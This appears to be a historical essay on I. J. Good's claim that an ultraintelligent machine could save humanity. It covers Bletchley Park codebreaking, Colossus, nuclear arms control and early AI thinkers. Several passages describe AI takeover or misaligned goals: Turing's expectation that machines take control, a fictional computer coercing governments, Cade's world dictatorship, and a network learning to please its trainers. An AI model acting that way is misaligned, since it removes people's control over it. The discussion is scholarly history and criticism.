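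The record may also make deadly events seem rarer than they are, because people can look back only on histories that left survivors. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect the "anthropic shadow". In the extreme case where any nuclear war would kill everyone, all observers would look back on sixty years without one, whether the risk was 3 per cent or 0.3 per cent. On this view, those years would not be evidence for either figure, and the probability of the higher figure would stay at 50 per cent.

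Not everyone accepts this reasoning. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but it would be odd for him to conclude that nothing needs explaining.

The dispute matters little for nuclear war, because most such wars would leave survivors. If one in twenty would kill everyone, counting only the histories in which somebody is alive after sixty years raises the probability of the higher figure from about 16 per cent to 17. The decades without nuclear war are decent evidence of how often such wars start, but not of how many would end in extinction. Because there have been none to learn from, estimates of that proportion have to come from models of smoke, climate and harvests.

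## Codebreaking at Bletchley Park as a precedent

Before Good wrote about the survival of man, he had used machines at Bletchley Park to help fight Germany. Barrat suggests that this experience shaped his later claim. Machines had helped to save Britain, so Good may have hoped that a far better machine would save humanity. Judging this suggestion requires knowing what the machines at Bletchley Park did and how much they left to people.

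### Naval Enigma

Good got his wartime job at Bletchley Park partly through chess. One of his interviewers was Hugh Alexander, a former British champion who knew him from rapid games in a London chess club. Good was also offered another war job, which turned out to be in radar, but he told Banks that German ciphers had seemed more romantic. Alexander met him at Bletchley station on 27 May 1941 and told him at once that the codebreakers were beginning to break the German navy's cipher. This was the work of Hut 8, the section Turing headed.

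Britain depended on food and fuel from overseas, and German submarines (U-boats) were sinking the ships that carried them. Barrat puts the losses at some five hundred Allied ships in the first half of 1942. The U-boats received orders and reported their positions by radio, so if the Allies could read the messages quickly enough, they could steer convoys away from the U-boats or send forces to sink them. By the summer of 1941 Hut 8 could read some messages within days, and sometimes sooner.

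The German navy enciphered its messages on Enigma, a machine with a keyboard like a typewriter's. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard and three rotating wheels, which replaced the letter with another. At least one wheel moved with every letter, so the substitution kept changing. The recipient needed an Enigma with the same wheels in the same order, the same plugboard connections and the same starting position to read a message. The German army and air force chose their three wheels from a set of five, which allowed 60 orders. The navy chose from eight, which allowed 8 × 7 × 6 = 336.

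Turing had designed a machine called the bombe to find Enigma settings, but it needed about 20 minutes for each wheel order. Testing all 336 orders would have taken one bombe 112 hours, and the U-boats would have moved by then (Zabell, 2023, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*). Turing therefore invented Banburismus, a pencil-and-paper method that could often identify the right-hand wheel. Knowing that wheel left 7 × 6 = 42 orders, which one bombe could test in 14 hours and several could test much faster.

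### How Turing scored evidence

Banburismus exploited the way the wheels turned. The right-hand wheel moved with every letter, and at one point in each rotation (two on some wheels) it also moved the middle wheel. This point differed from wheel to wheel. On wheel 2, for instance, it came after the letter E.

Suppose one operator starts a message with the wheels at AAA and another starts at AAH. After seven letters the first machine is also at AAH, unless its middle wheel has moved. Of the eight naval wheels, only wheel 2 would move the middle wheel between A and H. With any other wheel on the right, the first machine then goes through the same settings as the second did from its start, for as long as both messages last. If the codebreakers found this alignment, they could rule out wheel 2. Enough pairs of messages would rule out the other wrong wheels too. But Hut 8 did not know at this stage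 how far apart the two starting positions were, so its staff had to try up to fifty alignments for each pair.

Codebreakers could judge whether two unread messages were correctly aligned by counting the places where their letters matched. Some letters are much more common than others in ordinary language, so before encryption, letters at the same place in two German naval messages matched about once in 17 times. In a correct alignment, both machines had the same setting at each place and turned matching letters into matching letters, so the cipher texts matched at the same rate. In a wrong alignment, letters matched only by chance, about once in 26 times.

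Each match was therefore slight evidence for the alignment, and each mismatch was even weaker evidence against it. The Bayes factor measures the strength of such evidence. Combining independent pieces of evidence means multiplying their Bayes factors, which is slow by hand, so Turing added the logarithms instead. He explained the system in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper that GCHQ kept secret until 2012. A ban is the base-10 logarithm of a Bayes factor, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. The names come from Banbury, the town where printers made the paper sheets for the method. One deciban turns even odds into odds of about 5 to 4. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* describes the deciban as the smallest weight of evidence that a person can perceive by intuition.

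For a single pair of letters the scores are

match: 10 log₁₀ [ (1/17) / (1/26) ] ≈ +1.85 decibans

mismatch: 10 log₁₀ [ (16/17) / (25/26) ] ≈ −0.09 decibans.

If two messages overlap by 100 letters and nine of them match, the total is 9 × 1.845 − 91 × 0.093, or about 8 decibans. This is a Bayes factor of about 6.5 in favour of the alignment.

The alignment is still improbable. If exactly one of fifty alignments is right, and all were equally likely at first, the odds on any one of them start at 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 6.5 raises its probability from 2 per cent to about 12 per cent, so the codebreakers would need more evidence before they relied on it.

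Counting matching letters individually seldom gave enough evidence to confirm an alignment. A correct alignment earns only about 0.02 decibans per letter on average, and Enigma messages ran to 200 letters at most, so a full overlap would typically yield about 4 decibans. Turing got more evidence from the same messages by giving extra weight to runs of matches. When a common word appears at the same place in both texts, several letters in a row match, which hardly ever happens by chance in a wrong alignment.

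The method was already in use when Good joined, but he soon made it faster. The staff were writing scores in decibans to one decimal place. Good proposed using half-decibans, rounded to the nearest whole number, so that most scores would be single digits. He calculated that the rounding would lose little information, and he told Banks that the change must have halved the work on Banburismus.

Good made his other discovery on a night shift. To tell the recipient where to set the wheels, a German operator picked groups of three letters from a book, added two letters of his own choice and disguised the result with one of nine tables. Hut 8 had to work out which table was in use. Good noticed that operators had favourites when they chose their "haphazard" letters, and that about twenty messages were enough to identify the table. Looking back, he did not think this very important, but Joan Murray,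 who had worked with him in Hut 8, wrote to him in 1993 that it had become the regular method.

### What the machines did and what people did

The bombe automated a search by elimination. The codebreakers first had to guess a phrase that the message probably contained, such as a routine heading, and where it appeared. The bombe then ran through the wheel positions and rejected every one that led to a contradiction. It stopped at any position that survived, and people tested whether the message came out as German. If the guess was wrong, the run was wasted.

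In 1943 British and American factories began to produce more powerful bombes, which could search the naval wheel orders without help from Banburismus, and Hut 8 gave the method up that September. Good had spent two years on skilled work that faster machines then made unnecessary. He moved the same month to the section that Max Newman ran, called the Newmanry. (Good later gave the month as October and then as April, but Zabell prefers September, which Alexander recorded in 1945.)

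The Newmanry attacked a different machine, the SZ 40/42, which Bletchley called Tunny. The German army used it to encipher teleprinter messages between high commands, often thousands of characters long. A teleprinter represents each character by five on-or-off signals, which can be written as 0s and 1s. Tunny added two layers of 0s and 1s to the message. A separate set of five wheels produced each layer. No one at Bletchley had seen the machine, but the mathematician William Tutte and others had worked out its structure after a German operator sent two nearly identical messages at the same setting.

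The Newmanry had to strip off the first layer by finding the starting positions of its five wheels. The first two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which gave 1,271 possible settings for the pair. Because of a flaw in the design of the second layer, the right setting left a stream of 0s and 1s with perhaps 55 per cent of one symbol and 45 per cent of the other, while a wrong setting left an even mixture. Finding the right setting therefore meant counting symbols in the same long message 1,271 times.

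For a message of 5,000 characters, this takes more than six million comparisons. A clerk making one comparison a second, day and night, would need over ten weeks. Newman thought the work was mechanical and wanted a machine to do it. The first machine, the Heath Robinson, had to keep two loops of paper tape in step at 2,000 characters a second, and it often broke down. Good told Banks that one could diagnose some of its faults by the smell when it was about to catch fire.

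Engineers led by Tommy Flowers of the Post Office installed its successor, Colossus, in December 1943. *A Turing Enigma* (Randell, 2012) quotes a description by Donald Michie, Good's closest collaborator in the Newmanry. Colossus read one tape at 5,000 characters a second and generated the wheel patterns electronically instead of reading them from a second tape. The Mark 2 performed several counts in parallel, which raised the effective speed to 25,000 characters a second. At that rate, the ten weeks of counting would take about four minutes. Bletchley had about ten of these machines by the end of the war. The IEEE Computer Society credits Good with helping to design the Mark 2 and with more than half the theory for using it.

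Colossus ran automatically once started, but its arithmetic was little more than counting. People decided which wheels to try first and which combination of signals to count, and they set the switches and plugs accordingly. Good drew up decision trees to guide these choices. People also had to judge what a high count meant, which was easy to get wrong.

If Colossus counted 1,080 symbols at each setting, a wrong setting would score 540 on average and would score 606 or more by luck about once in 30,000 tries. With 1,271 settings to choose from, the Newmanry's staff at first put the odds that a setting with a score like 606 was right at 30,000 to 1,271, or about 23 to 1. The real odds were more like 3 to 1, according to the internal history that Good wrote with Michie and Geoffrey Timms in 1945.

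The staff should have compared how often the right setting scores exactly 606 with how often a wrong one does, but they had considered only how rarely a wrong setting scores at least 606. If the right setting yields 55 per cent of the favoured symbol, the ratio of these two frequencies, called the Bayes factor, is about 2,500. Since there are 1,270 wrong settings, the odds that the setting scoring 606 is right are about 2 to 1, and somewhat higher if no other setting scores nearly as well. Zabell simulated the case 1,000 times, using the scores of all the settings, and got average odds of 2.97 to 1.

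Good brought the deciban with him from Hut 8, and the Newmanry drew up charts for converting counts into decibans. A wartime note reproduced on the website Codes and Ciphers warned staff not to report a series of middling scores as "all certain", even if it looked convincing as a whole. Such a series was probably worth no more than 3 decibans, or odds of about 2 to 1.

The message was still unreadable when the Newmanry had finished with it. It then went to another section, the Testery, whose staff removed the second layer of encryption mainly by using their knowledge of German. Colossus made the Newmanry's work possible but did only the counting, and at the end of the war the section employed 26 codebreakers, 28 engineers and 273 members of the women's naval service.

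### Talk of thinking machines

Good told Banks that he and Turing had talked at Bletchley about the possibility of machine intelligence and about automatic chess. Michie later recalled joining these conversations and discussing a machine that would learn as a child does. In his 1965 paper, Good expected people to teach the first ultraintelligent machine by reward and punishment, an idea that may go back to the war.

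Turing had been thinking about machine intelligence since at least 1941, according to a publisher's synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's. During the war he circulated a typed paper on the subject, now lost, which was probably about learning and solving problems by rules of thumb.

After the war Turing said in public that such machines might get out of hand. In about 1951 he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio programme in Manchester whose regular panel included Newman and another Bletchley veteran, Peter Hilton. Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and compared this to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people have destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them. Wilks (2019), in *Is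 There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark Turing made in 1951, that even if people kept the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

Turing's argument, like Good's intelligence explosion, ends with machines surpassing people. Turing's machines improve through long life and conversation, whereas Good's improve by designing better machines.

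Turing had done more than Good to bring machines into the war, but in these remarks he did not suggest that thinking machines would rescue anyone. Working at Bletchley may have shaped both men's views of what machines could become, but it did not by itself lead to Good's claim about human survival.

### Did the war lead Good to the survival claim?

Barrat made the connection after a dinner with Golde Holtzman, a friend of Good's, who told him that three things stirred Good's feelings: the Second World War, the Holocaust and Britain's treatment of Turing, who was convicted in 1952 for a homosexual relationship. Barrat reasoned that if a machine could save the world in the 1940s, Good might have expected a much more intelligent one to solve humanity's problems in the 1960s. He writes that "it seemed time for a new Colossus", with the Soviet Union now the threat that the U-boats had been.

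In a 2006 memoir that Zabell quotes, Good recalled the feeling that the codebreakers were helping "to save much of the world (including Germany) from heinous tyranny", which he called a hard act to follow. Someone with that memory could easily come to think that a few clever people with the right machine can avert a catastrophe. But Good published the memoir four decades after the paper, and he was praising the efforts of the people in the Newmanry.

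Good also regarded Colossus as an ancestor of later computers. When Randell began to look into Turing's secret war work in about 1971, he came across a paper in which Good had listed a classified British codebreaking machine among the generations of general-purpose computers. Good traced a line from Turing's theoretical work of 1936, through the wartime machine, to the first computers at Manchester, although he thought von Neumann's plans had influenced the Manchester computers more. This makes it more likely that Colossus was somewhere in his mind when he wrote about future machines, but it isn't evidence about the source of his claim about survival.

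The 1965 paper does not give Bletchley as a reason for its opening sentence, but this is little evidence against Barrat. Good was bound to secrecy and did not speak publicly about his work at Bletchley until 1976, so he could not have given that reason in the paper even if he had it.

Good's statements once he was free to talk count for more. In his conversation with Banks, he spoke at length about codebreaking, Colossus and Turing, but he said the Perceptron and Hebb's book had provoked the paper on the ultraintelligent machine. That explains why he wrote a long paper about neurons, but not why he opened it with a sentence that has little to do with them, so Barrat could still be right about that sentence. However, in the 1998 note, where Good also described his work at Bletchley, he linked the sentence to the Cold War instead.

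Barrat also asked Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant, whether Good had ever talked of a computer saving the world again. Her answer, as Barrat reports it, did not mention the war. Barrat concedes that no straight line connects Bletchley Park with the intelligence explosion, only "a winding one with many influences". He quotes nothing in which Good drew the connection.

Bletchley certainly influenced the paper's methods, since Good's formula for meaning uses the quantity that Hut 8 measured in decibans. It is reasonable to conjecture that the war also inspired his opening sentence, but there is little evidence for it.

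Barrat's account contains two errors that affect the argument. He places Good in "Hut 18", which he says worked on the codes of all the Axis powers, but Good was in Hut 8, which dealt with German naval Enigma. Barrat also presents Colossus as the last in a series of machines that Turing and his colleagues designed to find Enigma settings, but the codebreakers used Colossus against Tunny and the bombes against Enigma. As Michie told Randell, Turing was not directly involved in designing the electronic machines.

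Britain was no longer at serious risk of defeat by the time the first Colossus arrived at Bletchley. The German navy had withdrawn most of its U-boats from the North Atlantic seven months earlier, in May 1943, after heavy losses. While the U-boats still threatened Britain's supplies, Good was adding up scores on paper. Colossus helped the Allies prepare the invasion of France and win sooner. If any machine helped to save Britain, it was the bombe, which relied on Banburismus.

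### How much codebreaking shortened the war

Barrat writes that the codebreakers probably shortened the war by two to four years. This is the estimate of Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence. Hinsley argued that without the decrypts the Allies could not have landed in Normandy before 1946.

Other historians think codebreaking mattered less. Clay Blair, in *Hitler's U-Boat War* (1996), argued that the U-boats never came close to cutting Britain off, since nearly all the ships in Atlantic convoys arrived safely. John Keegan, in *Intelligence in War* (2003), held that knowing the enemy's plans seldom wins a war without the force to act on them. The atomic bomb also complicates Hinsley's longer estimates, because the United States had one ready by July 1945 and might have used it against Germany if the war in Europe had continued.

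In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began to use an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Hut 8 could not read their messages regularly until December. This gap comes close to a test of whether Britain needed the decrypts to survive. The five hundred ships that Barrat mentions were lost in its first months. The lack of decrypts probably increased the losses, though many of the ships were sailing without escort along the American coast, where they would have been easy targets anyway. Britain survived the ten months, so although the decrypts plainly saved ships and lives, this episode does not suggest that the country would have fallen without them.

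Even Hinsley's estimate is about how long the war lasted, and is little evidence of whether Britain would have survived without the codebreaking. Barrat quotes Good's careful remark about Turing and the war: "I daresay we might have lost it without him." Good was claiming that Turing improved the odds of winning, so the precedent fits the loose reading of the survival claim but not the strict one.

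### Where the analogy fails

Even if Good had Bletchley in mind and the machines there did save Britain, that experience would be a poor guide to what an ultraintelligent machine could do about nuclear war.

Colossus was more flexible than its makers had planned. In February 1944 Good and Michie found a way to use it to discover the patterns on Tunny's wheels, as well as the wheels' starting positions. But it still counted only what people told it to count. It could not pursue aims of its own, and at worst it could break down or give a wrong number. Building it carried no risk of destroying humanity, so Britain's government could build as many as it could afford without asking whether the machine was more dangerous than the enemy. Good's control proviso shows that he knew an ultraintelligent machine would be different in this respect, but Bletchley offered no experience with a machine that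 posed such a risk.

The codebreakers could also tell when they had succeeded, because the right setting turned gibberish into German. They could make a hundred wrong guesses in a night and lose only time. A government that asks a machine how to avoid nuclear war cannot check the answer this way, because a bad plan may look as good as a sound one until somebody acts on it.

In the Atlantic, the British lacked information. Once they knew where the U-boats were, they could reroute convoys without Germany's consent. The nuclear standoff, by contrast, was mainly a political problem. Each government knew roughly what the other could do to it, and each kept its weapons because it did not trust the other to give them up. A machine might draft an excellent treaty, but two hostile governments would still have to sign it and keep to it, and one of them would be considering advice from the other's machine.

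Some of the danger of nuclear war did come from bad information, such as the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, and a machine that reliably recognised them would have made war less likely. But a secret advantage like the one Bletchley gave Britain could have the opposite effect. If one side could locate all the other's missiles, it might be tempted to destroy them in a surprise attack, and the other side, fearing this, might fire first. Bletchley helped one side defeat the other, but humanity could survive the nuclear standoff only if neither side tried to do so.

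Good could have answered that these are limits of Colossus, and that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better than any person at diplomacy as well as arithmetic. But then the hope rests on the definition rather than on what happened at Bletchley. Anyone who argues this way has to explain how greater intelligence would get two frightened governments to trust each other, and nothing Good saw in the war could have shown him that.

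## How the machine was supposed to save the human race

Good never explained how an ultraintelligent machine would keep two hostile governments from destroying each other, but he hinted at different kinds of help in four pieces of writing between 1959 and 1970.

### What Good's writings suggest

In the 1959 lecture for IBM, Good expected that once a machine costing perhaps $100 million was good enough to design a better one, people would hand "all the problems of science and technology" to machines and no longer need to work. Such machines could presumably cure diseases. It is harder to see what they would do about nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union already had the technology they needed to live in peace, and a machine that could solve every technical problem could also design better missiles.

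By 1962 Good had added political and economic advice to the machine's uses, in a passage that Barrat quotes. Some of that advice would only repair damage the machines had done. For example, if a machine ended disease and then worked out how to feed the resulting larger population, only the end of disease would count as a gain.

Besides the remark about microbes and men, Good's 1965 paper describes two uses for the machine that could matter in relations between governments, though Good does not make the connection. People would ask it to translate languages, and in time it would rapidly teach its own instructors. Leaders who had learned from the machine would not have to trust its advice without understanding it.

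The last hint is the most specific about peace and the hardest to interpret. The abstract of Good's 1970 article on the social effects of computers mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", based on "computerized international cooperation", without naming its author or describing how it would work. The abstract also uses the word "mentioned" for Good's own argument about ultraintelligence, so the proposal could have been his or someone else's. "Press-button peace" looks like a play on "push-button war", a common name for war fought with automatic missiles.

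Good (2003) indexed his own publications in *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography*. Under what seems to be the 1970 article, he lists a cashless society and the idea that capitalism and socialism were "tending to identity". If he expected computers to make the two systems alike, he may have thought that the rival powers would have less to quarrel about. But similar systems do not guarantee peace. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island on their border, although both countries were communist and had nuclear weapons.

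### Advice when leaders lack knowledge

A machine that gave clever advice could prevent a war that neither side wanted. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received four alarming reports within hours, including one of unidentified aircraft over Turkey and another of a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria. *Star Wars* (Rycroft, 1985) quotes a passage saying that General Andrew Goodpaster was reportedly afraid these events might trigger NATO's plan for a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. All four reports were wrong or had innocent explanations; the aircraft over Turkey were apparently swans. A machine that recognised the mistakes sooner would have reduced the danger that night.

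Leaders also lacked important facts in the Cuban missile crisis. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to invade Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. A good adviser might have warned them of the possibility.

Much simpler computers could already give some of this help. In the mid-1960s the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield thought a nuclear confrontation would probably begin with a minor conflict that got out of control. The Christian Science Monitor's *A computer system to aid peacekeepers* describes the system that he and Amelia Leiss designed in response, which let students and American officials compare data on more than 60 small wars since 1945. It did far less than an ultraintelligent machine would, since it retrieved facts and left the judgement to its users.

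Knowledge helps less when the governments understand their situation but still don't trust each other. Gomer (1961), in *Some Thoughts on Arms Control*, observed that people accepted arms control in principle, much as they accept goodness, but agreed on little else about it. Game theory shows why. Suppose two governments have promised to disarm, and each can either do so or secretly keep its weapons. The table scores the results for one of them, and higher numbers are better.

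| | The other disarms | The other keeps its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| This government disarms | 3 | 0 |
| This government keeps its weapons | 4 | 1 |

Each government scores one point more by keeping its weapons, whatever the other does, so both keep them and score 1 when both could have scored 3 by disarming. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An adviser that understood the table perfectly, but cared only about its own government's score, would tell it to cheat by keeping its weapons.

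### Verification as a substitute for trust

Good could have replied that a sufficiently clever machine would change the table. It might invent a way of detecting hidden weapons, for example. Let *v* be the chance that either side detects the other's cheating in time to rearm, in which case both score 1. Let *q* be the probability, in this government's judgement, that the other will keep its promise. Disarming is then the better choice when

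*q* > (1 − *v*) / 2*v*.

The government needs to be more than 50 per cent sure it can trust its rival if inspectors would catch half of all cheating, but only about 6 per cent sure if they would catch nine-tenths. Better detection can therefore remove much of the need for trust, and inventing it is the kind of intellectual task at which Good's machine would excel.

The result depends on how bad it is to be the only side without weapons. If that means destruction, a score of 0 is much too high. If the score is −99 instead, the government has to be about 85 per cent sure it can trust its rival, even when inspectors catch nine-tenths of cheating. A government that fears destruction could safely ignore its doubts only if a machine made detection almost perfect.

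The physicist Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, wrote *On Disarmament* (1961) for a meeting of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons. He argued that the difficulties of inspection looked almost insurmountable only because people approached them wrongly, by imagining a foolproof treaty that spelled out every inspection measure. If he was right, a new idea might have achieved what years of negotiation had not.

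Human inventions did improve verification. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, and by the autumn of 1961 they had helped show that it had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than many Americans had feared. The satellites needed no Soviet consent, and when the two governments agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, they relied on such methods to check each other.

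But ingenuity also helps cheats. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. If both governments had ultraintelligent machines, one government could use its machine to look for weapons while the other used its own to work out how to hide them, and we can't tell from Good's argument which would win.

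Sometimes the technique already existed and politics stood in the way. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet leaders thought of inspectors as spies. Yet in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let Americans visit missile bases and watch the gates of a missile factory. That work did not require great intelligence. A machine in 1963 could have helped only by persuading the Soviet leaders to let the inspectors in.

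### A machine on one side

A machine owned by one government might make war more likely. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, had described the mechanism in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

Suppose a government expects to lose half its people if it strikes first and nine-tenths if it waits and its rival strikes. If it cares only about limiting losses, it has reason to attack once it puts the chance of being attacked above five in nine. The threat of retaliation normally keeps the chance well below this, but a machine that could find every missile and submarine would remove that protection, so the rival might strike before the machine was ready.

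lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes a writer named Cade who saw the political side of this in 1966. Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly dominate the world, so somebody was bound to build one. The others would have to submit to machines of their own or be ruled by nations that had already done so. A government that limited what its machine knew would get worse decisions from it, and one that told it everything would in effect have surrendered control.

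The early history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would provoke an attack. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own. But the Soviet Union could not have destroyed the United States in those years. By the 1960s it could do enormous damage immediately, so it could have attacked instead of waiting.

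One could answer on Good's behalf that the machine would foresee all this and might advise its owners to share the machine, or to give up some weapons first as a sign of good faith. This is reasonable if they follow the advice, but a government that had spent billions to gain an advantage might not want to give it away.

The machine could also end the standoff by force. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, which is unrelated to the Bletchley machine, an American computer in charge of nuclear missiles joins with its Soviet counterpart to impose peace by threatening to destroy cities. This would remove the need for governments to trust each other and might keep the species alive. Cade expected the process to end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth. Good did not propose this, and his control proviso requires people to stay in charge.

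### A machine that both sides trust

Sharing the machine would avoid the fear of a one-sided advantage, and "computerized international cooperation" may have meant something like this. But two governments able to build, guard and obey a common machine would already have much of the cooperation it was supposed to bring about.

The United States had run into this difficulty with the atomic bomb. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Americans would have kept their bombs until controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both claimed to accept international control, but the plan failed largely because neither would take the first risk.

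Szilard imagined a way round the problem in his 1961 story *The Voice of the Dolphins*. American and Soviet biologists set up a joint institute in Vienna and report that they have learned to communicate with dolphins, which turn out to be far more intelligent than people. The dolphins' advice helps bring about disarmament because it seems to come from neither side. By the end, the narrator has reason to suspect that the scientists made up the dolphins and did the thinking themselves.

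An artificial adviser would seem less neutral, because somebody has to build it. Good's theory would only partly explain how the machine's neural network behaved. Neither Soviet nor American engineers could read such a network line by line to check that the other side had not biased it.

Still, the two governments would not have to trust the machine about everything. They could test a design for a better seismograph, wherever it came from, on explosions whose size they already knew. Each could also run its own machine and accept only proposals that both machines recommended. This limited cooperation might lead to more, so the problem is not completely circular. It is hardest to solve for advice that nobody can test in advance, such as a forecast of how the other government will behave once it has disarmed.

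### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was much less hopeful that machines could rescue humanity. Good knew him, and in the 1959 lecture he reports something Wiener had told him about the origins of a model of the neuron. In his 1960 *Science* paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener considered a machine that learned to run a nuclear war by playing war games, as officers do. He wrote that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of "every interest we have at heart, even that of national survival".

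Wiener returned to the problem in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* He retold W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation when a factory machine kills their son. They get what they asked for, but they did not think to say what they would not give up for it. Wiener thought machines might grant wishes in the same way.

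The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a more ordinary version of the point in the 1970s. In Time's *The Age of Miracle Chips*, he warned that computers do what people tell them to, which may be very different from what people had in mind, and that a faulty program might make a military computer fire missiles at the wrong time.

A powerful machine asked to make nuclear war impossible could in principle do so by helping one side conquer the other. An ultraintelligent machine would surely understand that the person didn't mean this, but it could understand the wish without having the aim of fulfilling it. Good had said in 1959 that people would need to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Wiener was most worried about machines that act too fast for people to intervene, so his warning has less force against the adviser Good described in 1962, whose suggestions people could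 still reject.

Wiener also disagreed with Good's expectation that people with such machines would no longer need to work. He wrote in the 1964 book that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock", because using the machines well would demand more of human intelligence.

### Engelbart's alternative

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, had a worry similar to Good's. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report he finished in October 1962, he argued that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or production, and that people needed solutions ever more urgently. He proposed making people better at solving problems.

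Engelbart treated a person's ability as the product of a system that included language, tools, methods and training. To show how much tools matter, he had people write with a pencil tied to a brick. They wrote slowly and badly, and he suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have developed different habits of thought. He also imagined the opposite case, in which an architect designs a building at a computer screen and immediately sees the consequences of each change.

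Douglas Engelbart wanted researchers to use their new tools to develop better ones. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that people remain part of every cycle and set its speed. In December 1968, Engelbart's group demonstrated the computer mouse, linked documents and shared on-screen editing with colleagues about thirty miles away.

Engelbart's plan was a practical version of the idea that somewhat better thinking might be enough. Good could have replied that problems would keep growing and that people would eventually fall behind, however good their tools. Neither man measured how fast the problems were growing. Engelbart's tools had the advantage that people could use early versions within a few years.

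### The hotline, the test ban and the non-proliferation treaty

Meanwhile, governments were reducing the danger through ordinary negotiation. According to American Heritage, the United States and the Soviet Union came to talks because they were aware of how destructive their own arsenals were. The two governments made two agreements between Good's first draft and his amended version.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreement, on a direct communications link, in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and Khrushchev broadcast his final answer on the radio to save time. The hotline was a pair of teleprinters joined by cable, with a radio link as a backup. Both sides used a commercially available Norwegian cipher machine, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods.

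In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship and had no other purpose. The hotline reduced the danger of misunderstanding, but it did nothing to stop a leader who wanted war and gave little help against a false alarm that left only minutes to decide.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from a distance, so they could agree without the inspections they had disagreed about. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before. France and China did not sign.

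The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons dealt with a different danger, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Kennedy had said in March 1963 that he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear plants. Those with weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and the treaty probably deserves part of the credit, along with American and Soviet pressure on allies. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left. The existing powers also kept building weapons, and the world's stock of warheads grew from under 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

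None of these agreements ended the nuclear standoff. If Good meant that only an ultraintelligent machine could make it impossible for the two powers to destroy each other, he could still be right. But within about five years of his first draft, when nobody could have started to build the machine, the agreements had made some causes of war less likely. It is hard to say how much they lowered the yearly risk, because the decades without nuclear war do not show which precautions mattered.

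Nuclear arms treaties can end easily, which gives Good's argument some support. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. But a treaty drafted by a machine could end the same way.

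## Good's warnings about control beside his call for speed

Several years before Good claimed that humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine, he warned that intelligent machines might exterminate humanity. Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* Turing later cited, had predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. lukeprog quotes Butler as wanting people to destroy every machine before that happened. Good also took the danger seriously, but he wanted people to build intelligent machines.

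### The 1959 lecture

Good gave a lecture on Perceptrons on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed in June 1959. In it, he predicted the explosion and said that whether it led to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. People could influence the result by giving the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good's definition of learning, from earlier in the lecture, may explain why he thought the aim so important. Something with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns when it uses experience to improve the procedure. On this definition, learning changes a machine's methods but not its aim, so a machine that began with the aim of serving people would keep it however clever it became. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making such machines safe, supports part of this in its *Intelligence Explosion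 FAQ*. It expects a superintelligent machine to try to keep its original goals, because keeping them helps it achieve them. But a machine would try just as hard to keep a badly chosen goal. Good did not explain how engineers would give an aim to a network that starts out partly random and learns from reward and punishment. Such a network might learn to please its trainers rather than to serve people.

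Good ended the lecture with a reason to hurry. Because he expected useful machines to arrive suddenly, he thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, as some researchers were already doing with programs for chess and geometry. He said this work would "lengthen the transition period" and give people a chance to adapt.

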